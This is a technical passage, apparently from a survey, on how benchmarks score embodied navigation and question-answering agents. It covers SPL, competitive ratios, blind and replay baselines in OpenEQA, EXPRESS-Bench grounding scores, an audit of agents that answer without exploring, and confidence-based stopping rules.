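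The split between unavoidable and wasted distance applies to averages over many episodes. In a single episode, a 20-metre search may be long only because of bad luck, and a robot that ignores every clue may still walk straight to the suitcase. The split also depends on what an evaluator expects the agent to know. The 4.8 metres are waste only if the robot could have known that one bedroom was more likely than the others to contain the suitcase. That is reasonable to expect of an agent built on a VLM that has learned a lot about how people live, but an agent that only measures distances to walls could not have avoided the extra distance.

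### The competitive ratio

The worst-case figure of 5 is an example of what computer scientists call a competitive ratio. As LaValle (2020) defines it in *Competitive ratios*, it is

the maximum, over all environments e, of (cost of the plan that does not know e in advance) ÷ (cost of the plan that does)

*Optimal Strategies for Weighted Ray Search* (2017) describes the competitive ratio as the overhead that comes from lack of information. The ratio compares the searcher's path with that of a traveller who knows the map, and SPL uses the same baseline. SPL inverts the ratio and averages it over a set of episodes, whereas the competitive ratio is the value for the worst environment.

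LaValle illustrates the ratio with a short-sighted cow looking for the gate in an endless straight fence. If the cow knows that the gate is exactly one unit away, but not in which direction, it tries one side and then the other, and travels at most three units. If it knows only that the gate is at least one unit away, the best it can do is zigzag, doubling the distance each time, which gives a ratio of 9. Suppose the cow turns back at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 metres on alternating sides, and the gate is just beyond the 8-metre turning point. The cow walks 62 metres out and back before the final 8, so it travels 70 metres to a gate 8 metres away, a ratio of 8.75. The ratio approaches 9 as the distances grow.

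Blum, Raghavan and Schieber, in *Navigating in Unfamiliar Geometric Terrain*, consider a robot that knows its own position and the target's but discovers obstacles only when it reaches them, much as in point-goal navigation. The obstacles are rectangles with sides running north–south and east–west, each at least one unit thick, and the target is n units away in a straight line. They prove that the best achievable competitive ratio for a robot that follows fixed rules grows in proportion to √n, so it doubles when the target is four times as far away.

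Their strategy is easiest to follow when the target is a long north–south wall n units to the east. The robot heads east within an imaginary strip of width W, initially n. When an obstacle blocks it and the nearest corner is less than W ÷ √n away, the robot goes around and returns to its line. Otherwise it follows the obstacle south until it can pass or reaches the edge of the strip, and then it works its way back north the same way. After about √n of these sweeps, or when it meets an obstacle that spans the whole strip, it doubles W and starts again.

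The robot travels a distance proportional to W in each sweep, so it travels about W√n over √n sweeps. The obstacles in a sweep overlap, so even a traveller with a map has to move at least W ÷ √n north or south to get past them, which adds up to at least W over √n sweeps. The robot's travel divided by the shortest path is therefore at most proportional to √n.

No fixed set of rules can improve on this rate of growth, a result that Blum and colleagues credit to Papadimitriou and Yannakakis. Blum and Chalasani give a short proof in *An On-Line Algorithm for Improving Performance in Navigation*. An opponent who knows the robot's rules fills the plane with bricks, notes which ones the robot touches, and removes the rest. The robot would touch the same bricks again and take the same long route, but the gaps now allow a much shorter one. They calculate that the ratio is at least √n ÷ 12. With obstacles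 one metre thick, this exceeds 1 only for targets more than 144 metres away, so the bound is uninformative for a robot crossing a flat. The theorem describes how the ratio grows with distance, and that growth depends heavily on the obstacles' shape. Blum and colleagues report that if all the obstacles are squares, the best ratio stays close to 1.5 at any distance.

Blum and Chalasani also show that the ratio falls when the robot repeats the same trip and remembers what it has seen. The best average ratio over k trips is proportional to √(n ÷ k), so over four trips it is half the ratio for a single trip. A robot that has been in the building before can therefore avoid some of the searching that a first visit requires.

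### Buildings where no constant ratio is possible

With three bedrooms the worst-case ratio is 5, and with m bedrooms it is 2m − 1, which grows without limit as m increases. Blum and colleagues prove the equivalent for mazes. Their robot is still given the target's location, but only one of several passages towards it is open. Each wrong passage adds twice the length of the shortest path to the journey. Since an opponent can add passages without moving the target, no function of the target's distance can bound the ratio. If the maze has V corners, no strategy can guarantee a ratio better than (V − 10) ÷ 6, even if it makes random choices. For a maze with three passages, this bound is 3. The suitcase robot can achieve the same ratio on average by randomising the order in which it searches the bedrooms, since its expected travel is then 12 metres wherever the suitcase is.

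One simple rule, which Blum and colleagues attribute to Rao and colleagues, comes within a constant factor of this lower bound. The agent always goes to the unexplored corner nearest to the places it has already visited, which closely resembles going to the nearest frontier. The rule's ratio is at most 2V, which is up to about twelve times the lower bound.

López-Ortiz and Schuierer, in *Walking Streets Faster*, consider a robot that can see its surroundings but does not know where its goal is. In a floor plan with many narrow spikes, the goal may be in the last spike that the robot explores, and the ratio again grows in proportion to the number of corners. A constant ratio is possible in floor plans called streets, where every point on the left-hand wall between start and goal is visible from somewhere on the right-hand wall, and vice versa. A winding corridor can be a street, but a hallway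 with deep side rooms usually is not, and most homes are more like the hallway.

For household robots, then, the worst-case ratio largely reflects the number of doors. It also doesn't account for some doors being more likely than others to lead to the goal, which is knowledge a VLM is supposed to give the agent.

### What else could serve as the reference?

The full-map shortest path is the easiest reference to compute, and it is the same for every agent. However, a traveller who follows it must already know both the building and the goal's position, and so explores little. In the object-navigation data from *Habitat-Web* (Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues, 2022), simulated robots that followed shortest paths saw 33 per cent of the accessible floor, while people who had to search saw 68 per cent.

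The reference that separates unavoidable search from waste is the best strategy given a prior, a set of probabilities for where the goal might be. Finding this strategy for three bedrooms means comparing only six search orders, but ten bedrooms have 3,628,800. Koutsoupias, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1996) prove in *Searching a fixed graph* that finding the order with the shortest expected search is NP-hard even when the searcher has the complete map, so no known method solves every large case quickly, though they do offer approximations. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis find that the problem is at least as hard when parts of the map are also unknown. The evaluator also has to choose the prior, and reasonable people could choose differently.

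An intermediate reference would be a searcher that has the map but doesn't know where the goal is. Fleischer, Kamphans and colleagues (2004), in *Competitive Online Approximation of the Optimal Search Ratio*, ask how much knowing the environment would help such a searcher. The same comparison in a benchmark would separate the detour caused by not knowing the building from the detour caused by not knowing where the object is.

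Human searchers provide a reference that needs no explicit prior, because people bring their own knowledge of houses. Ramrakhya and colleagues paid people online to steer simulated robots in search of objects. On the validation episodes, their SPL was 0.425, the same figure Cai and colleagues report for people. On the training episodes it was 0.399, compared with 0.949 for programs that followed the shortest path as closely as the fixed steps and turns allowed. The best possible strategy must score at least as well as people with the same sensors, but it could score much better, since people forget rooms and take wrong turns. Human runs are also expensive to collect. The 80,000 object searches in the collection averaged 243 steps each, and a new building or camera requires new runs.

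A simple frontier explorer is easier to use as a baseline, because it can run every episode automatically. Liu and colleagues define a variant of SPL that replaces the shortest path with the path their explorer takes in the same episode. The explorer recognises the goal from the simulator's labels, so it never has to approach an object to check what it is. Its search rule also makes assumptions. *Information Gain Is Not All You Need* (2025) points out that always going to the nearest frontier implicitly assumes the best remaining route is equally long from every frontier, which is rarely true when one frontier leads into a cupboard and another into a corridor.

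| Reference | What it takes to compute | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Full-map shortest path | A standard route-finding program | The traveller knows the building and the goal's position |
| Best strategy given a prior | Exact solution only for small cases, otherwise approximation | The chosen probabilities are right, and the agent could know them |
| Human searchers | Many paid runs for each set of buildings | People search well, with sensors like the agent's |
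| Simple frontier explorer | One automatic run per episode | The explorer's rule is a sensible standard, and it recognises the goal reliably |

Using an explorer's path as the reference makes the score depend partly on luck. Suppose the agent and the explorer each search the three bedrooms flawlessly, in their own random order. If the explorer finds the suitcase in the first bedroom it searches, the agent can score as low as 0.2. If the explorer finds it in the last, the agent scores 1 whatever its order. The agent's average score is about 0.79, even though it searches as well as the explorer. An agent that copied the explorer's order would score 1.

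This may explain part of a result in *StopWatch*. Liu and colleagues trained their agent on the explorer's own searches. When they also gave it correct information about which objects were in view and the distance to the goal, it succeeded in 91.6 per cent of episodes on one benchmark, and they conclude that it searched nearly as well as the explorer. Its score against the explorer's path was 0.68, or about 0.74 when divided by the success rate. The shortfall could come from searching in a different order or from real waste, which the score does not separate.

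The explorer also failed to find the goal in 4, 24 and 19 per cent of episodes on the three benchmarks. If the formula still uses the explorer's path in those episodes, it sets a very lenient standard for them.

### Does a fixed reference still rank agents correctly?

One defense of SPL is that it compares all agents against the same reference, the shortest path in each episode, so the best searcher should still score highest even if no agent gets near 1. This is correct within a single episode. If two agents both succeed, the one with the longer path never scores higher, whichever reference the benchmark uses.

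The results in *StopWatch* also support the defence for whole benchmarks. Liu and colleagues scored six systems on three benchmarks against both the shortest path and the explorer's path. Scores were considerably higher with the explorer's path, rising from 0.365 to 0.507 for their own system on one benchmark, but the six systems kept the same order on all three. Even VLFM and LightNav-0, which scored 0.302 and 0.280 with the shortest path, kept their order with the explorer's, at 0.398 and 0.380. However, success rates on that benchmark ranged from 26 to 70 per cent, and a failure scores zero with either path. The order could therefore reflect differences in success more than in search quality. Comparing agents with similar success rates would be a harder test.

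Averaging SPL over episodes can give the higher score to the agent that travels further. Suppose a robot is looking for keys that are either on a shelf 2 metres to the west, with probability 0.2, or in a garage 10 metres to the east, with probability 0.8. A robot that checks the shelf first travels 11.6 metres on average and has an expected SPL of 0.77. One that checks the garage first travels 12.4 metres on average but has an expected SPL of 0.82. It scores higher because the 4-metre detour to the shelf lowers the score in four episodes out of five, while the 20-metre detour to the garage sharply lowers it in only one. If the reference is the path of the robot that checks the shelf first, instead of the shortest path, that robot scores 1 and the other scores 0.82. The ranking therefore depends on the reference path, at least when agents do well in different episodes.

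Chance also makes it hard to compare agents that perform similarly. Batra and colleagues warn that SPL varies widely because each episode either succeeds or fails. Luck in the order of search adds more variation. In the three-bedroom example, the flawless robot and the one without memory differ by 0.04 in expected SPL, but over 100 episodes each, chance typically shifts the difference by about 0.05. It takes a thousand or more episodes to tell them apart confidently.

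The defence does not apply to comparisons between benchmarks. Batra and colleagues advise against comparing SPL across datasets or subsets whose shortest paths differ greatly in length. The number of places to search matters even when the lengths are the same. With ten equally likely bedrooms instead of three, each still 4 metres away, flawless search has an expected SPL of only 0.21. A robot that scores 0.21 there is searching as well as possible, while one that scores 0.47 with three bedrooms may be re-entering rooms it has already checked.

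Reporting a simple explorer's score next to the agent's can make SPL easier to interpret without changing the formula. *LGR* (2025), which uses a language model to rank frontiers, compares its method with choosing frontiers at random in three workspaces. SPL rose from 0.366 with random choice to 0.426 with the language model in one workspace, from 0.328 to 0.359 in another and from 0.324 to 0.335 in the third. The random explorer's scores show how much of each figure an agent can get without any knowledge of houses, and that the language model added very little in the third workspace. Without them, the higher figures would suggest that the agent wastes more than half of its travel. If scores in the third workspace vary as much as in the three-bedroom example, evaluators would need several thousand episodes to show that a gain of 0.011 is more than chance.

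## Does a correct answer show that the agent explored?

An agent in embodied question answering (EQA) can answer from where it starts, so it can be right without exploring. For example, a robot in an upstairs bedroom could report that the stove is off without leaving the room. Most stoves are off most of the time, so the robot would usually be right, and a benchmark that scores only the answer would give it full credit. To measure how often such guesses are right, researchers use a blind baseline, a model that answers the benchmark's questions without images.

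### How OpenEQA scores an answer

OpenEQA, from 2024, has 1,636 questions that people wrote after watching recorded tours of homes and offices. For 557 of them, an agent can also start where the tour started and explore the building. Recent papers mostly use this active part, called A-EQA, and often only 184 of its questions.

Agents answer in their own words, so a program cannot simply check the answer against a key. Majumdar and colleagues instead have a language model, GPT-4, read the question, the human answer and the agent's answer, and give a mark σ from 1 (wrong) to 5 (a perfect match). The overall score, LLM-Match, is

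C = (1/N) × Σᵢ (σᵢ − 1) ÷ 4 × 100%

A mark of 1 earns no credit, a 3 earns half and a 5 earns full credit. In one example in the judge's instructions, the question is who is standing at the table, the human answer is "woman", and the reply "Jessica" gets a 3.

Majumdar and colleagues tested this judge by having four people mark 300 answers without knowing where each came from. The people's marks had a rank correlation of 0.91 with GPT-4's, about as high as their correlation with one another. On 100 of the answers, the correlation with human marks was 0.88 for GPT-4, but only 0.61 for GPT-3.5 and 0.63 for LLaMA 2. Several later papers use GPT-4o, which Majumdar and colleagues did not test.

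GPT-4 is therefore a good substitute for a human marker, but neither has access to the agent's observations. Both give "the stove is off" the same mark whether the agent checked the knobs or guessed.

For efficiency, Majumdar and colleagues weight each mark by path length, as in success weighted by path length (SPL):

E = (1/N) × Σᵢ (σᵢ − 1) ÷ 4 × ℓᵢ ÷ max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ) × 100%

Here pᵢ is the number of steps the agent took, and ℓᵢ is the number of steps in the tour the question is based on. The tour is not a shortest path, because the scripted agent that recorded it stopped every metre to look around. The max term in the formula caps scores at 100 per cent, although Majumdar and colleagues say that higher scores are possible in theory because the tour is not a shortest path. An agent that goes straight to the answer therefore gets the same efficiency as one that takes as many steps as the tour.

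An agent that does not move also gets full efficiency, because the ratio is 1 when pᵢ is 0. *Hypothesis Graph Refinement* (2026) gives an LLM-Match of 35.9 for blind GPT-4o on the 184 questions and leaves its path-weighted score blank, but by the formula that score would also be 35.9. Two of the exploring agents in the same comparison had higher LLM-Match scores, 46.9 and 47.2, but their path-weighted scores were only 23.4 and 33.3. The path-weighted score is meant to reward well-aimed exploration, yet it would rank both agents below a model that never moved.

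### How far guessing gets on OpenEQA

In the original results on A-EQA, blind GPT-4 scored 35.5 and people who watched the tours scored 85.1. GPT-4V, the best exploring system, scored 41.8. It ran on only 184 questions, which gave its score a standard error of 3.2 points, so its lead over the blind model could be due to chance. Two systems that gave GPT-4 a written list of the objects they had found scored slightly below the blind model.

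Majumdar and colleagues attribute the blind score to the regularity of houses. For example, GPT-4 answers "brown" when asked the colour of a staircase railing, and many railings are brown. Some kinds of question are much easier to guess. Blind GPT-4 scored 54.2 on questions about what things are for, such as how to cool down a room, 47.2 on the state of objects, such as whether a door is open, and 25.3 on recognising objects. The stove request is about the state of an object, where a blind model gets almost half the marks.

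OpenEQA also adds blind guesses to the scores of agents that can see. When an exploring agent says it does not have enough information, the evaluation replaces its reply with the blind model's guess. Majumdar and colleagues introduced this rule to give cautious agents an informed chance, because LLM-Match treats abstaining as a wrong answer. For one of the systems that worked from lists of objects, the rule raised the score from 12.4 to 34.4, so nearly two thirds of the score came from a model that had seen nothing. For GPT-4V it added only 1.2 points. *HIMM* (2026), which reports a rise in LLM-Match from 58.3 to 65.6, still uses the rule, with GPT-4o answering without images whenever the agent gives no answer. The path term is then zero, so the guess adds nothing to the efficiency score, but it still counts towards LLM-Match.

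Scores on A-EQA have risen quickly. In *ObsGraph*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) re-ran the earlier agent 3D-Mem with the same version of GPT-4o that their own agent used. 3D-Mem scored 49.6 on LLM-Match and their agent scored 54.5. The path-weighted scores were 37.0 and 45.0. With 184 questions, the five-point lead in LLM-Match is uncertain.

In the newest results, agents that explore score far above the blind baseline. *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (November 2026) gave every agent 40 actions on the 184 questions. The blind baseline, which answers from the question alone, scored 38.9. Gemini 4 Argon scored 84.5 exploring by itself, and a system that combines the findings of several explorers scored 84.4. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and two other models scored between about 68 and 78. Argon's score is close to the human score of 85.1, although the people watched a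 recorded tour and answered the full set of questions.

A model without images scores 38.9, so guessing cannot explain a score of 84.5, and these agents must have answered many questions from what they saw. How much they had to explore is less clear, because an agent may be able to see some of the answers from where it starts, and a question-only baseline leaves out even that first view. A stationary baseline, which looks around once from the starting position and then answers, would show how much of the gain over the question-only baseline comes from moving.

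### Checking the answer against what the agent saw

A benchmark can also check whether each answer is supported by something the agent observed. *Beyond the Destination* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced EXPRESS-Bench for this purpose, and its score rewards these grounded answers.

Each question in the benchmark was written from the view that contains its answer. A program picks a random start and target on the same floor of a scanned building and computes the shortest sequence of moves between them, keeping routes of 10 to 100 steps. GPT-4o-mini then receives the view at the end of the route and writes questions and answers about it, as if the owner of the house were asking. People then remove or reword questions that have more than one possible answer. For example, a question about a bedroom stays only if the building has no other bedroom or if that bedroom is the nearest to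 the start. The benchmark contains 777 trajectories and 2,044 questions, with an average route of 39.8 steps and 6.6 metres.

Jiang and colleagues classify 62.3 per cent of OpenEQA's questions as ambiguous, compared with 9.7 per cent of their own. But when Majumdar and colleagues built OpenEQA, they had two people check each question and dropped any that either found ambiguous, so the two teams presumably mean different things by the word.

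To score an answer, a VLM receives the question, the correct answer, the agent's answer and the agent's final camera view. It gives two marks. The correctness mark σ runs from 1 to 5, as in OpenEQA. The grounding mark δ is 1 if the view shows what the question is about and the agent describes it accurately, 0.5 if the view is relevant but the description is wrong, and 0 if the view is irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues call the combined measure Exploration-Answer Consistency. Its formulas are

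C = (1/N) × Σᵢ (σᵢ × δᵢ) ÷ 5 × 100%

E_path = (1/N) × Σᵢ (σᵢ × δᵢ) ÷ 5 × ℓᵢ ÷ max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ) × 100%

where ℓᵢ is the length of the reference route and pᵢ the distance the agent travelled. They also report C*, which sets every δ to 1 and so marks the answer alone, and d_T, the average walking distance from where the agent stops to the target position.

In one of their examples, the question is whether the artwork on the living-room wall is colourful. The agent correctly says it is, but its final view does not show the artwork. The answer gets a σ of 5 and a δ of 0, so their product is 0. OpenEQA's judge gives the same answer full marks. The table compares this case with two others, assuming that the reference route is 6 metres long and the agent travelled 8 metres.

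| Agent's answer | Final view | σ | δ | C* | C | E_path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful | No artwork | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Colourful | Artwork | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Not colourful | Artwork | 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 7.5% |

A wrong answer given in front of the artwork scores higher than a right answer given elsewhere. That is reasonable if the aim is to reward agents for going to look, but it means C does not measure accuracy.

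EXPRESS-Bench also uses a different scale from OpenEQA. Because C* divides σ by 5, an agent that is wrong every time scores 20, whereas it would score 0 on OpenEQA's LLM-Match. Blind GPT-4's C* of 58.96 corresponds to an average mark of 2.95, or about 49 on OpenEQA's scale.

### What EXPRESS-Bench found

Three blind language models scored between 57.25 and 59.15 on C*, the answer score. Four exploring agents scored between 60.24 and 63.95, and Fine-EQA, which Jiang and colleagues designed, scored highest. People who reviewed the reference routes scored 83.99. Exploration therefore added less than 5 points to the best blind model's score, while people scored about 25 points above it.

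The grounding mark cut every exploring agent's score by more than a third. Fine-EQA fell from 63.95 to 40.55, a plain frontier explorer from 60.24 to 38.60, and an agent that wandered at random from 62.75 to 36.95. The random agent scored higher than the frontier explorer on answers alone (C*), but lower once grounding was counted.

The distances suggest that most of the agents did not reach the target position. Fine-EQA ended an average of 6.43 metres from it, and the random agent ended 7.26 metres away. An agent that never moved would end about 6.6 metres away, the average length of the reference routes. Fine-EQA therefore finished hardly any closer on average than it began, although Jiang and colleagues take its figure as a sign that it approaches targets effectively. A few very long excursions may have raised the average, and an agent can read some answers from across a room. Even so,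 the figure is consistent with the low grounding scores.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the random agent's ungrounded answers to hallucination, meaning that the model makes up what it has not seen. But they instructed the answering model to guess when the image does not contain enough information and to avoid saying that it is unsure, so many of the ungrounded answers may simply result from the model following instructions. To test whether an agent can detect that it has not seen enough, a benchmark would have to allow it to answer that it is unsure.

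Later work has improved on these scores but has not settled what they mean. *FAST-EQA* (2026) claims a 7 per cent improvement over the previous best answer score on EXPRESS-Bench, using an agent that prioritises accuracy over a short path. *EviSeek* (November 2026) compares its agent with a simpler one that relies on a single model and colour images. The simpler agent explored but still gave worse answers than the blind reference, while EviSeek's agent did better than the blind reference and had the highest path-weighted score of the systems compared. The simpler agent may have done worse because images of the wrong place mislead a model that would otherwise have guessed well.

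### Problems with the judge and the final view

The grounding score requires a model to interpret an image, which is harder than comparing two short texts. Majumdar and colleagues checked their judge against people, but Jiang and colleagues report no such check for theirs. The same judge also produces both σ and δ from the same image. If it overlooks a lamp in the corner, it may lower both scores, and the formula multiplies the two errors.

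Questions whose correct answer is "no" are particularly hard to score. Suppose a robot looks over a whole bedroom and correctly reports that there is no mirror. The judge is instructed to give a grounding mark of 0 when the object in the question does not appear in the image, so a judge that followed this rule literally would give the robot no credit. The judge may apply the rule less literally. But Jiang and colleagues find that Fine-EQA is relatively weak on questions about whether something exists once grounding counts, and the rule could be part of the reason.

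The judge also receives only the final image. A robot that reads the stove's knobs, turns towards the door and then answers would get a grounding mark of 0, because its last image shows a hallway. A robot that stops in the wrong bedroom and correctly counts two pillows there could get a 1, because the image shows pillows and the judge has no information about where the robot is. Judging only the final image suits EXPRESS-Bench better than most benchmarks, since every question comes from a single view at the end of a route. This method could not be used for a question such as how many bedrooms a house has.

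Many current agents store images as they move and answer from several of them, so the judge should see the ones they used. *Prune-Then-Plan*, for example, describes a case where two agents gave answers that their selected snapshots did not support.

### The audit "Answering Without Arriving"

*Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, November 2026) instead kept the questions fixed and varied the evidence given to the answering model, so any change in accuracy had to come from the evidence and not from the difficulty of the questions.

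The test set has 200 episodes in 53 computer-generated houses. For each episode, a planner recorded a reference route to a target object, such as a sink. A quarter of the routes stay in one room, and the others pass through two, three, or at least four. The agent has to find the target and then answer multiple-choice questions, 800 in all, about what was visible along the reference route. One question is whether the robot saw a sink before a houseplant. A program wrote the questions from the simulator's log of which objects were visible in each image, so it could store each question with the images that are supposed to support its answer. Random guessing would get 33.0 per cent of the questions right.

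The same model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered under five conditions:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 39.0% |
| Question, options and name of the target's room | 45.4% |
| Question, options and images the agent gathered itself | 45.5% |
| Question, options and images from a replay of the reference route | 57.4% |
| Question, options and stored images from the reference route | 58.5% |

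When the agent gathered its own images, the model saw the current view and the type of target at each step, and chose a move. After the episode, it answered questions from an evenly spaced sample of those images. All its moves were valid, but it did not reach the target in any of the 200 episodes. On average it took 12 actions and travelled 1.03 metres, while the reference routes averaged 6.6 metres within a single room and 22.9 metres through four or more rooms. In an example from a pilot run, the agent took eight actions without changing its position and stopped more than 4 metres from the target. It still answered both questions correctly, including one about whether a toilet was visible in the kitchen.

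The accuracies for each question type imply that the agent answered 364 of the 800 questions correctly and the blind model 363. Without the blind model's score for comparison, a reader could easily take the agent's 45.5 per cent, which is well above chance, as evidence that it had explored the houses with some success.

In the replay condition, the simulator carried out the recorded moves and passed the model the images stored with each question. Accuracy was 11.9 points higher than in the agent's own run, so the route contained some evidence that the agent had not collected.

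Garg and colleagues also tested MomaGraph-R1, a model trained to describe scenes as graphs of objects and relations. It reached no targets either. In their set-up it answered only after declaring that it had arrived, and it gave usable answers to 128 of the 800 questions. It got 54 right, which is 42.2 per cent of its usable answers but 6.8 per cent of all questions, so the first figure means little without the number of questions it answered.

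### How much weight the audit can bear

Qwen3-VL-4B is a small model, with about 4 billion parameters, and the navigating agent had no memory of earlier views. The newest A-EQA results show that its failure to reach any target is not typical of current agents. But *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) also reports a gap between answer scores and task success, with several smaller models having moderate answer accuracy but almost no success at the tasks. GPT-5.5, the best model in the paper's interactive tests, completed 83.2 per cent of the tasks and answered 73.6 per cent of the questions correctly.

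The stopping rule accounts for some of the failures. An episode ended after eight consecutive steps without a change of position, including steps spent turning or tilting the camera. At 30 degrees a turn, an agent that stopped to look around would be cut off after 240 degrees, before it had completed a full circle. This rule ended 172 of the 200 episodes. The other 28 also failed, so a higher limit might not have helped much, but the success rate of zero still reflects both the agent and the rule.

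Garg and colleagues ran each condition once. With 800 questions, a score typically shifts by nearly two points depending on which questions the test happens to include. That variation is too small to explain the gain from replay, but the near-perfect match between 45.5 and 45.4 is partly a coincidence, as the scores for the separate question types confirm.

| Question type | Questions | Blind | Own images | Replay |
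|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence across rooms | 131 | 61.1% | 61.1% | 69.5% |
| Count over the whole route | 120 | 33.3% | 27.5% | 30.5% |
| Number of rooms visited | 116 | 28.4% | 32.8% | 68.1% |
| Existence | 113 | 57.5% | 40.7% | 71.4% |
| Seen, then gone from view | 102 | 36.3% | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| Which room | 80 | 65.0% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| Order of first sighting | 73 | 43.8% | 57.5% | 73.2% |
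| Counting | 65 | 36.9% | 38.5% | 46.2% |

The agent's own images changed its results a good deal. It got 42 more questions right than the blind model in four of the question types and 41 fewer in three others. The blind model was also given the name of the target's room, which was not in the agent's answering prompt. This may explain why the blind model did so much better at saying which room something was in. A fair comparison would give the name to both or to neither.

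Some of the questions are flawed. In questions about the number of rooms visited, the number of stored images equals the correct answer in 69 of 116 cases. A model that only counted its images would score 59.5 per cent, not far below the 68.1 per cent in the replay condition. For questions about objects that disappear from view, the program stores the first and last images in which the object is visible but can leave out the later image that shows it gone, so the replay images often do not support the correct answer. In questions about order, a model can score 60.3 per cent from the options alone.

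The correct answers can also differ from what the agent experienced, because they describe the reference route even though the questions ask what the robot saw or did. If an agent stays in the first room and is then asked how many rooms it entered, the true answer of one is marked wrong because the accepted answers run from two to four. Garg and colleagues keep such questions because a deployed system would face the same consequences for not having gone where it should.

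The main result holds without the two question types that had faulty image selection. On the remaining 582 questions, the blind model scores about 50 per cent, the agent with its own images about 45 and the replay condition about 59. The agent still gains nothing over the blind model, and the correct images still help.

The 11.9-point gain from replay may not come entirely from the route, because replay also selects the images that bear on each question, while the agent's own run used an evenly spaced sample. Giving the model an evenly spaced sample from the reference route would show how much of the gain comes from the route alone. Garg and colleagues conclude that the missing accuracy lies in evidence the agent never gathered. That holds for the part that replay recovers, but the model still got more than 40 per cent of the questions wrong with the selected images, so answering was a bigger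 problem for it than exploring. Some of the objects it had to recognise covered only about 33 pixels.

### What an EQA benchmark has to control for

At a minimum, benchmarks should report a blind baseline that uses the same model and prompt as the agent, including any room names. If the questions are multiple choice, benchmarks should also report an options-only baseline. Both scores should be given for each type of question, because correct answers to a type on which the blind model scores 60 per cent are weak evidence of exploration, even when the overall blind score is low. Benchmarks should report a stationary baseline alongside these. If an agent that explores for 40 actions scores no better than one that turns around once at the start, its travel did not improve its answers.

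Baselines set the lower end of the scale, and a replay of a good route sets the upper end. Without the replay, a low score could mean either that the agent missed the evidence or that the model could not interpret it. The replay should select images the same way as the agent's own run, and the number of images should not depend on the answer. Garg and colleagues also propose running the replay with the image content removed to test whether the model uses the images at all.

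A benchmark should report how often the agent reached a place from which it could see the answer, how many questions it answered, and how many it answered correctly after reaching such a place. Embodied-BenchForge has a score of the last kind, which counts a task only if the agent both completes it and answers correctly. Benchmarks should count abstentions separately and not replace them with blind guesses. Path-weighted scores should not give an immediate guess full marks for efficiency.

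These comparisons use averages over many questions, so they don't show whether a particular answer rests on evidence. That requires a grounding check like the one in EXPRESS-Bench, applied to all the images the agent answered from. The judge doing the check should be able to recognise when the images support a correct "no", and its scores should agree with human scores on a sample of answers.

Benchmark designers can also make the answers to their questions harder to guess. Garg and colleagues suggest placing objects in rooms where people would not normally keep them. A benchmark could also include the same kitchen twice, once with every burner off and once with one left on. A robot that always reports that the stove is off would then be right half the time.

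## How do benchmarks judge when an agent should stop looking?

An agent that explores still has to decide when it has seen enough. It may be wrong if it answers before it has the evidence, but continuing to search afterwards wastes time and energy and gives it more chances to bump into things.

The answer alone doesn't show whether an agent stopped too early or too late. An agent that stops early may guess correctly, so some benchmarks check whether answers are grounded. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the agent stopped early either, because, as Garg and colleagues point out, it may have seen the evidence and then lost it. An evaluator can judge the stop itself only by knowing when the agent had what it needed, which is easiest to determine when the goal is a place.

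### Passing the goal without stopping there

Oracle success counts an episode as a success if the agent comes within the required distance of the goal at any step, even if it doesn't stop there. It is the success rate the agent would have had if someone who knew the goal had told it when to stop. The survey by Wang and colleagues gives 3 metres as the typical distance, and interprets a large gap between oracle success and ordinary success as a sign that the agent has difficulty learning when to stop.

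*ASENA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates on Room-to-Room instructions. In the ASENA system, a general coding model steers the robot by writing programs and can also call a small navigation model, ASENA-VLN.

| Agent | Test | Oracle success | Success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-Nav | Full set | 71.6% | 58.6% | 13.0 |
| ASENA-VLN alone | Full set | 72.6% | 68.7% | 3.9 |
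| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 tasks | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with ASENA-VLN | 100 tasks | 83% | 72% | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 tasks | 90% | 87% | 3 |

RynnBrain-Nav and ASENA-VLN reach the goal about equally often, so nine of the ten percentage points between their success rates come from whether they stop there. Giving Claude Sonnet 5 the navigation model helped it reach more goals, but it still went past about as many goals as before.

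The gap measures only one of the two errors, failing to stop at the goal. An agent that stops short of the goal or gets lost fails on both measures, so it doesn't add to the gap. Wandering can widen the gap, because a robot that tours every room has an oracle success of 100 per cent wherever it ends up. Wang and colleagues also define the distance as a straight line, so a robot can count as reaching a goal on the other side of a wall.

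### Stopping when one answer is left

In question answering, the robot may be able to see the answer from several places or need to combine several views, so you can't tell from its position when it should stop. In *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which opens with the example of a robot sent to check whether the stove is off, the agent keeps a list of possible answers and stops when only one is left.

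To test the method, the researchers built HM-EQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions about 267 scanned buildings. GPT-4V wrote the questions from random views of each building, and the researchers removed questions that were too simple or mentioned objects a person could not see in the views. One question asks whether the speaker left a jacket on the bench near the front door. Each question has four options, and if only two make sense, the other two contain text telling the model not to choose them. The step budget is three times the square root of the floor area in square metres, which gives 30 steps for 100 square metres and 60 for 400. The robot can move up to 3 metres in one step.

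At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It shows a VLM the current image and the question, and records the probability p that the model gives each option.
2. It asks the model whether it is confident about answering from this view. The probability of "yes" is the view's relevance, r.
3. It calculates r × (1 − p) for each option, which serves as the evidence against that option.
4. It permanently removes every option for which this value exceeds a threshold h.
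5. It stops if one option is left, and otherwise moves on to another frontier.

Ren and colleagues write the score with the opposite sign, as r × (p − 1), which gives the same rule. They describe the score as high when the view is relevant and the model is confident. But the formula also makes it high for every option when the view is irrelevant, and the method depends on this. If the robot is facing a blank wall, r is close to zero, so the view removes no options, however confident the model is in its guess.

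The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses cases with known answers to limit how often a rule goes wrong. The researchers let the agent explore N calibration scenarios and record, for each one, the strongest evidence that it ever found against the correct option. They sort these N values from smallest to largest and set h to the value in position

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

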